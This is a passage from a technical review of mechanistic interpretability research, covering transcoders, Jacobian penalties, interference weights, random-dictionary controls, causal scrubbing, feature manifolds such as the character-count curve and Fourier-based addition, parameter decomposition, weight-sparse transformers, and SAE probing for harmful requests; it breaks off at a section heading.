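Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It activates on p and outputs p, which is correct. The faithful solution needs three active features on this input, one for each 1, whereas the datapoint solution needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours memorising p, and does so more strongly the more often p appears. In Olah's experiments, the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty determined whether datapoint features formed. Repeating p in 5 per cent of the data was enough to produce one. The transcoder still had features for the three separate numbers, but training had tilted them so that they stayed inactive on p.

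The network and the transcoder respond differently to a small change in the input. Let λ be 1 and b be 2. On p itself, p · x is 3, so the datapoint feature's strength is 1 and the transcoder's output is correct. If the first number rises to 1.1, the network returns 1.1, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The transcoder returns 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, because p · x is now 3.1 and the feature's strength is 1.1. Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs in the transcoder, but only on its own input in the network.

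Language models memorise some texts, and a datapoint feature for one of those texts would be faithful. But the existence of such a feature isn't enough to tell whether the network memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training adds a penalty for any difference between the two tables:

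‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the example, the network's table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the datapoint feature's table has ones everywhere. Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Full tables would take too much computation for a large model, so Olah instead compares how the two respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

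Penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's removed the datapoint feature but left the features for the three numbers slightly tilted. The transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be the wrong goal. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that other features share, its Jacobian will include side effects of the sharing, which an explanation shouldn't copy. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

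### Replacing features with transformations

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, suggest changing the parts that make up the replacement. They object that transcoders shatter a computation into very narrow pieces. For addition, a transcoder learns a separate feature for each case, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", although the model may represent numbers in a way that lets one operation handle many cases. Their alternative, a MOLT, replaces the MLP with

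ŷ = sum over t of φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × UₜVₜx

The direction eₜ and threshold bₜ determine when transform t is active, and φ is the activation function. An active transcoder feature adds a fixed direction to the output, whereas an active transform multiplies the whole input by a matrix, UₜVₜ, so what it adds depends on what else the input contains.

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, when both used the same number of active parts. In 18L, the MOLTs' Jacobians also matched the original MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did. Larger transcoders matched it less closely than smaller ones, while the MOLTs' match varied less with size.

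The transforms match better because each one can respond to changes in many input directions, while each active transcoder feature responds to changes in only one. A transcoder with 88 active features can therefore respond to changes in at most 88 directions, whereas a single transform can respond to between 32 and 512, depending on its size. This also makes the comparison uneven, since one active transform can be far more complicated than one active feature.

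Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active, for example on full stops or Spanish text, but found it harder to say what it did. In one graph, a "France" transform carried the influence of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which explains very little. MOLTs describe only the steps between representations, so researchers still need SAEs to describe the representations.

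### Connections that do no useful work

Even if the features were perfect, the connections between them would still be a problem. Because features overlap, nearly every pair has a fixed weight between them, even if the two are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) defines interference weights as those that either worsen the model's predictions or don't improve them.

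Interference weights are part of the network, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. But they result from a shortage of space, not from anything the network learned to do. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a small network from different random starting points, only the useful weights matched between the copies.

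Researchers can't simply discard the small weights, because useful and interfering weights overlap in size. In 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the largest positive weights between features (those beyond the 99.9999th percentile) connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Attribution graphs avoid most of this problem by including only the features active on one prompt.

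Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They fitted a transcoder to the model's MLP and wrote out every weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths through the model outweigh it, but anyone reading the weights from "IN" in order of size would see it first.

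Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. By effectiveness, the "utions" weight fell about three orders of magnitude below the most effective weights from "IN", and "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

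Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 per cent of the weights and raise the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. But cutting the expanded model back to the size of the original, which left about 1 per cent of the weights, seriously damaged its predictions. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights were helpful on average. Preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would still take an estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that better filtering won't be enough, and that a readable description of the whole model will need different units.

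Another approach is to train a network with few weights from the start. Drori repeated an experiment of this kind in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and found evidence that the small, readable circuits extracted from such networks did not match how the networks worked.

### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

One useful test of an interpretability method is whether it produces equally convincing explanations of something with no mechanism to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. A language model could still describe the features about as accurately as those of trained networks, and the usual measures of dictionary quality were also broadly similar.

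A random network still receives real text, and different tokens still produce different activations. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The features of trained networks may still be more abstract, but an average score for the accuracy of descriptions doesn't measure abstraction. So a feature people can describe isn't necessarily part of anything the network learned to compute. Similarly, the transistors that Jonas and Kording found to be tuned to brightness did not help to set the brightness.

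Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had random, fixed decoder directions, while the encoder learned as usual. The second had random, fixed encoder directions. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

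One of their tests was causal editing. They gave the token "Paris" some of the feature strengths of "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still outputting French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and success at keeping the language.

| Version | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
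| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 60% | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different SAE designs. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90 on a test of how well short descriptions predicted when features were active.

Only the soft-frozen version nearly matches full training, and its features are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one, so training can move each feature a long way towards almost any direction. The versions with a fully frozen part did clearly worse on both measures in the table. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features had descriptions that scored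 above 0.7.

The results still cast doubt on the usual tests. A dictionary of random directions explained more than half of the variance and allowed a fair amount of editing. When the researchers chose the single best feature for recognising a labelled concept, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both reached 70 per cent accuracy. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They suggest requiring any new design to beat the random versions by a wide margin. They did not test transcoders.

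### New combinations of familiar concepts

A dictionary with the wrong features may look right until familiar concepts appear in an unfamiliar combination. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a feature that points between them reconstructs both, and the mistake shows only when one occurs without the other. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations made from known concepts. In a simple version of the design, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. The test is whether the dictionary can identify concepts 1 and 3 when they appear together.

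SAEs failed on the new combinations mainly because many of the directions they had learned were substantially wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder was to blame, since it computes every feature's strength in a single pass and has learned which concepts usually occur together. They kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search that finds the best strengths separately for each activation. This did not fix the problem. When they gave the same search the true directions, it identified the concepts almost perfectly at every scale they tested. Engels and colleagues similarly found that a slower search barely reduced the nonlinear part of an SAE's error.

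Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning the directions, and don't take it as evidence against superposition. In theory, about 920 dimensions are enough to identify 100 active concepts out of a million, and many language models have thousands of dimensions. An older dictionary-learning method found better directions when there were few concepts, but it also failed as the number grew.

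### Standards that charge for everything left out

Most of these tests check whether the things an explanation includes behave as expected. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test, which also penalises an explanation for what it leaves out. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what information each part carries. The test then replaces the network's internal activity with activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

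In the XOR network, suppose the explanation is that e and f matter only because they show whether a and b differ. The test can then replace e and f with their values from any other input with the same answer to that question. The sum e + f doesn't change, so neither does the output, and the explanation passes. The CLT's circuit, however, implies that i doesn't depend on the first layer's neurons at all, so the test can replace e, f, g and h with their values from a random input. This makes the network's answer independent of the correct one. Since the correct answer is true for a quarter of the inputs, the two agree with a probability of (1/4)² + (3/4)², or 62.5 per cent. The explanation fails because the network is now wrong more than a third of the time.

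Applying the same rule to a feature dictionary would mean treating reconstruction error as unexplained and replacing it with the error from another input. A local replacement model instead adds back the error from the original input. Chan and colleagues used the test on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and on the attention heads that continue repeated text in a two-layer language model. Their first explanation of those heads left much of the performance unexplained, so they had to refine it.

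Causal scrubbing requires a precise explanation of a particular behaviour, which is hard to write for a large model. Its score can also miss rare failures because it is an average over sampled inputs, and two mistakes in an explanation can cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues cite work showing that faithfulness scores for circuits can depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how researchers remove or replace activity.

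Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) went further in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using explanations of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They studied small transformers trained to name the largest of several numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them to get its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of the network, and eight numbers would give about 280 trillion inputs.

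Explaining how a network works can make a proof of its accuracy much shorter. If the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most, a proof can check these two facts from the weights without running the network on every input. The proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

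The networks had a single attention head and no MLP, the component that transcoders were designed to imitate. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a main obstacle to going further. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to no more than about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify that allowance until the proof guarantees almost nothing, even if the network works well and the explanation is mostly right.

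## Computation that does not split into single directions

A feature dictionary could reconstruct every activation and respond to interventions as the network does, but still divide the computation into the wrong pieces. Describing a circle as a hundred short straight lines covers the whole shape, but the description is long and leaves out that the shape is round. Feature dictionaries can have the same problem when a network stores a quantity along a curve, because a simple operation on the curve becomes a large set of connections between the features that cover it.

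### Two meanings of "linear"

The usual justification for dictionaries is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Olah pointed out in the same 2024 Anthropic update as his coffee-shop estimate that this conflates two claims. The first is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so that they combine by addition and a feature grows more intense as its vector gets longer. The second is that each feature is one-dimensional.

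If both claims hold, an activation has the form

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ is its strength. If only the first holds, it can have the form

x = r₁m₁(θ₁) + r₂m₂(θ₂) + …

Here rᵢ is the strength of a feature and mᵢ(θᵢ) is a point on a curve. For a weekday feature, θᵢ would give the day and rᵢ the strength. The features still add and scale, but the direction of each can vary. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

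Olah thought it mattered much more that features add and scale than that each has one dimension. If features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. He expected most existing methods to need little change if some features had several dimensions.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear examples of multidimensional features in language models, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Any two ordinary features span a plane, so they needed a definition that would exclude such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as a place's latitude and longitude could be, or that never occur together, as two breeds of dog could be. Position on a circle does not split in either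 way. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0, and they do occur together, because at most angles neither is zero.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for features that do not split into single directions. An SAE with only two features for a circle would have to activate both at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it tends to learn many features around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped SAE features by direction and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups gave circles of days, months and years in calendar order, and all three ranked in the top 28 on a measure of irreducibility. The researchers were unsure why they hadn't found more.

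The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving Mistral 7B, an open model, questions such as "Two days from Monday is". It answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the activation on the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carries the starting day.

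Olah had suggested that continuity would be a reason to treat a circle as one feature instead of several, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. Later tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B suggest less continuity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation around it in equal steps. When they did this early in the network, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

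Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the model's predicted hour, but changing it in other directions shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model seems to store the time of day mostly in those directions. In 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

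Engels and colleagues didn't include continuity in their definition, so this doesn't refute it. But it makes weekdays weaker evidence against dictionaries, because one feature per day might describe these activations well and lose little except the order of the days.

### How a model counts characters

A better case is a quantity that can take many values and that a model has to compare with another quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied one in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to predict where each line ends. Its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths in characters, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line so far, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is.

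In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the word would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph. On the word "called", it shows two features for the current position, one active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. These combine with features for the width of the previous line to activate features for the distance to the limit. The distance features then combine with features for the planned word and lead the model to predict a new line. Across many texts, the researchers found ten features for the character count. Each covers a range of counts, the ranges widen as the count grows, and usually two features are active at a time. The researchers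 compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

They then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions, so the dictionary missed very little when judged by reconstruction.

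What the curve adds is an explanation of how the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head does this by multiplying the two representations, and a straight line would make the comparison useless. If count i and width k were just lengths along a line, the head's score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. A circle is enough to show how a curve solves the problem, although the real one has more dimensions. Put count i at an angle of αi and width k at αk. If the head first rotates the count by αε, its score is

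cos(α(i + ε − k))

The score is highest when ε characters remain (k − i = ε), and the same rotation works for every width. With α = 2 degrees and ε = 5, for example, the score peaks at 45 characters for a width of 50 and at 75 for a width of 80.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do roughly this. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's weights transformed them so that each count lined up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A single head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together could. In late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word varied along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where the line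 should break above one where it shouldn't in 91 per cent of comparisons.

Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Changing the count from 42 to another number in those six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the earlier line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

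The discrete features can describe the same head, but less simply. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, each head would have 100 weights between them, and a reader would have to notice that together these weights amount to a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". Neither variance explained nor a replacement score would measure it, because the discrete description leaves nothing out.

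The features were still essential for finding the curve. The team first tried to study the task without them and failed, partly because it didn't know that the model represents line width separately from character count, or that the width appears only on the line-break token. The curve was also unusually easy to draw, because anyone can count the characters and label the activations with the count. For steps that involve meaning, such as planning the word "aluminum", the researchers had only the features.

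### Addition as lookup and as rotation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 looks like a collection of rules of thumb, with separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. The last digit depends on a lookup feature that responds to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and promotes answers ending in 5.

The network needs lookup features as an intermediate step because adding one contribution from each number isn't enough to detect a sum such as 5. Suppose a feature's score is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, and the feature is active when the score is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the scores for those two sums add up to the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions appear in both pairs. If the first two scores are positive, at least one of the others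 must be too, so the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

The rules also appear outside the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports the same kinds of feature in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum. But the rules are hard to recognise from examples. An automatic method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) described and grouped the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. It gave only 12 of the 1,885 groups a name that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to visible tokens, such as digits and plus signs, or to numbers in general, yet the groups scored well on the usual tests of feature descriptions.

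In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. Earlier work, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), had found periodic patterns inside GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models, during addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

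cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Each period T gives a circle. On the circle for T = 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as 0.5, the position for 5. On the circle for T = 100, 36 and 59 are at 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn, which add up to 0.95, the position for 95.

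To test this in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the nine-quantity description of the correct one. This had 86 per cent of the effect of restoring the correct activation. Using nine directions chosen for their variance achieved 73 per cent of that effect, and a description using powers of the number achieved 37 per cent. The nine-quantity description did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. They also couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs turn the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum.

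*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that step in Llama-3.1-8B. It identifies 28 neurons in one MLP, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. Each of the 28 fires at regular intervals as the sum increases. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period, although a single neuron viewed alone looks like a rule of thumb. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22.

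In this model, the rules and the rotations are mostly two descriptions of one mechanism, in which individual neurons follow rules and groups of neurons carry out rotations. The two descriptions don't match completely. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answers by moving its activations around them, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Haiku's graph also contains features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and a few periodic components don't describe these features well.

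Feucht and colleagues' results also change how we should interpret the circles of days and months. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the intermediate result from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60 per cent of cases the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and it never named a month. At the token where the model answers, a circle of months appears only several layers after the addition. The model therefore represents months on a circle but doesn't add them by moving around it. Engels and colleagues' intervention is compatible with this, since it showed only that the circle encodes the starting point.

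### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether directions could ever fully explain a network's computation. He accepts a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some things as directions. In the strong form, every mechanism in a network can usefully be broken down into such directions, each with its own function. Finding many good features supports the weak form but gives little evidence about whether other kinds of mechanism exist.

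One of Smith's objections is that the strong form explains too little. If a model understands a concept because a feature for it is active, we still have to explain what makes that feature mean the concept. Smith answers that the feature's meaning comes from what the rest of the network does with it, so researchers should use function to understand representations, not the reverse. He also argues that a system can represent something tacitly. One chess program might rank moves by an explicit rule. Another might search through possible continuations and behave as if it followed a rule, although no part of it stores one. A network that worked like the second program might have no feature for the rule it seems to follow.

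The strong form also seems to predict that a large enough SAE will settle on one true set of features, but Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. A commenter objected that current methods can't show whether the hypothesis is false or the true features are just incomprehensible to people. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear function but didn't fit the hypothesis would count against it, and gave the circles found by Engels and colleagues as an example. In a later review, he thought he should have used "is" instead of "could be" in the title *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He still considered SAEs useful for exploration.

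Olah's distinction between the two meanings of "linear" partly answers this objection. Researchers need only one direction to look for a fixed meaning in an activation, or to add a vector that makes a model talk about that meaning. Any point on a manifold gives such a direction. For example, "Tuesday" can be a direction even if it is also a point on a circle. Results obtained this way therefore still hold even though some features are multidimensional.

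But as Olah notes, a manifold has infinitely many such directions, and none of them need be special. This makes it harder to count the features a dictionary has missed. Ten features cover the character-count curve, and a larger dictionary could use 150, but neither number is the correct one. The reply also doesn't help with tacit representation, where there may be no direction or curve to find.

### Dividing the weights instead

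Training stores what a network has learned in its weights, so *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) finds it natural to look for mechanisms there. Parameter decomposition does this by dividing the weights into parts instead of the activations. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces:

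W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece turns an input x into (v · x)u, so it reads along v and writes along u. If v is at right angles to x, the piece outputs zero. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term makes the pieces add up exactly to the original weights.

Training optimizes the division so that the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input. It must also be possible to remove the remaining pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. A transcoder has no such requirement, because it replaces the MLP with a different function and doesn't have to account for the original weights.

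The removal test should also prevent features from splitting. Suppose a transcoder has two near copies of one detector, each for a different kind of text, with only one active at a time. In a parameter decomposition, the two copies would have to share the original detector's weights. Because both read nearly the same direction, removing the supposedly unneeded copy on any input would change the output, so the split would fail the test.

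The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), worked only on toy networks. Apollo Research reported that it recovered most of their known mechanisms, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. Each component also took as much memory as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computing resources needed by using the simpler pieces and testing random combinations of removals, but their models were only slightly larger. The 2026 version searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains against it. It was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

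Its clearest advantage over dictionaries is in attention, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that spread across several attention heads and together perform a recognisable function, such as detecting "it" followed by a verb like "is". Compared with transcoders, their pieces gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts, split less and were about as easy to interpret. They also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which is a demanding test of an explanation, though they describe it as a proof of concept.

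Parameter decomposition hasn't yet been shown to handle a computation like the character count. A rotation in a plane needs at least two of the pieces it splits the weights into, so someone has to recognise that they belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues have a way of grouping pieces, but they rarely used it because most pieces were interpretable alone. Like dictionaries, parameter decomposition also relies on sparsity, so it couldn't separate a network's mechanisms if the network used all of them on every input.

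Llama-3.1-8B has over 100 times as many parameters as the largest language model in these experiments. In a May 2026 post, narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", a forecast that the published results don't yet test.

### Networks trained with few weights

Training a network to be easy to decompose may be easier than decomposing an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which training forces most of the weights to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits sufficient for the tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary. But Drori later questioned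 whether such circuits are faithful.

With fewer weights, researchers can also study them one at a time. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The tests used small models, including one trained on code and one trained on simple stories.

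Researchers have to train a weight-sparse transformer as a new model, which is less capable than an ordinary one, and its circuits don't explain any model already in use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting the two with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing model and those of a sparse one. Researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other. A bridged model would still need the same faithfulness tests as a transcoder.

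## What dictionaries lose on practical tasks

Researchers need some theory of what a network's right parts are to judge whether a dictionary or a parameter decomposition divides it correctly, but they can test a dictionary on a practical task without one. For example, they can take texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and train one classifier on the network's raw activations and another on the dictionary's features. If the feature-based classifier does worse, the dictionary has lost information that the task needs or made it harder to use.

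### What the comparison measures

The usual classifier for raw activations is a linear probe, which learns a direction w and gives each activation x the score w · x. Since x is the reconstruction x̂ plus the error e,

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe given only the reconstruction can't use the last term. In the first section's example, the dictionary reconstructed the activation (3, 0.3) as (2.8, 0). It would also reconstruct (3, 0) as (2.8, 0), with the same feature strengths. If the second number were 0.3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, a probe on the raw activations could separate them perfectly, but no classifier could do so from the features.

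Features can also help a classifier. A linear probe uses thousands of dimensions and may learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in formatting. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this, so many researchers expected it to work better on unfamiliar text. The encoder's thresholds also filter out faint signals, which a linear probe can't do.

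These studies score a probe by how often it ranks a positive example above a negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Köster and Olshausen scored their models of V1 the same way.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help to detect harmful requests. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Other prompts contained a harmful request but were innocuous because the user only wanted its word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

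The linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction, which tests for lost information without limiting the probe to a few features. With a published Gemma Scope dictionary, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The probe therefore misranked about one unfamiliar pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the raw activations. With a fine-tuned dictionary, the drop was 0.039. Most of the damage probably doesn't show on familiar prompts because they contain many cues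 to harmfulness, and a probe can use another when the dictionary loses one.

Smith and colleagues couldn't say exactly why the probes with few features fell short. The dictionary may be missing some of the directions it needs or may have learned them badly. It's also possible that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a small set of features would do badly even with a perfect dictionary. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, citing this experiment, other groups' negative results and known problems such as poor feature sensitivity.

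### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines, because any single task could be a bad match for dictionaries. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers imitated someone who tries several methods on validation data and then uses whichever did best. They did this because trying many dictionaries and reporting the best result would have favoured the dictionaries by chance. They started with five ways of classifying raw activations, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe), nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They then added probes on 16 or 128 dictionary features and measured how much the final test score improved.

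With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve the average score under any of these conditions.

They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to recognise sentences containing "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description did not mention that it worked only in English. On some tasks, removing features that a language model judged irrelevant recovered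 a small part of the lost performance, so misleading features weren't the main problem.

Among eight dictionary designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones had slightly higher probe scores, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, warns that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks.

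### A result in favour of features

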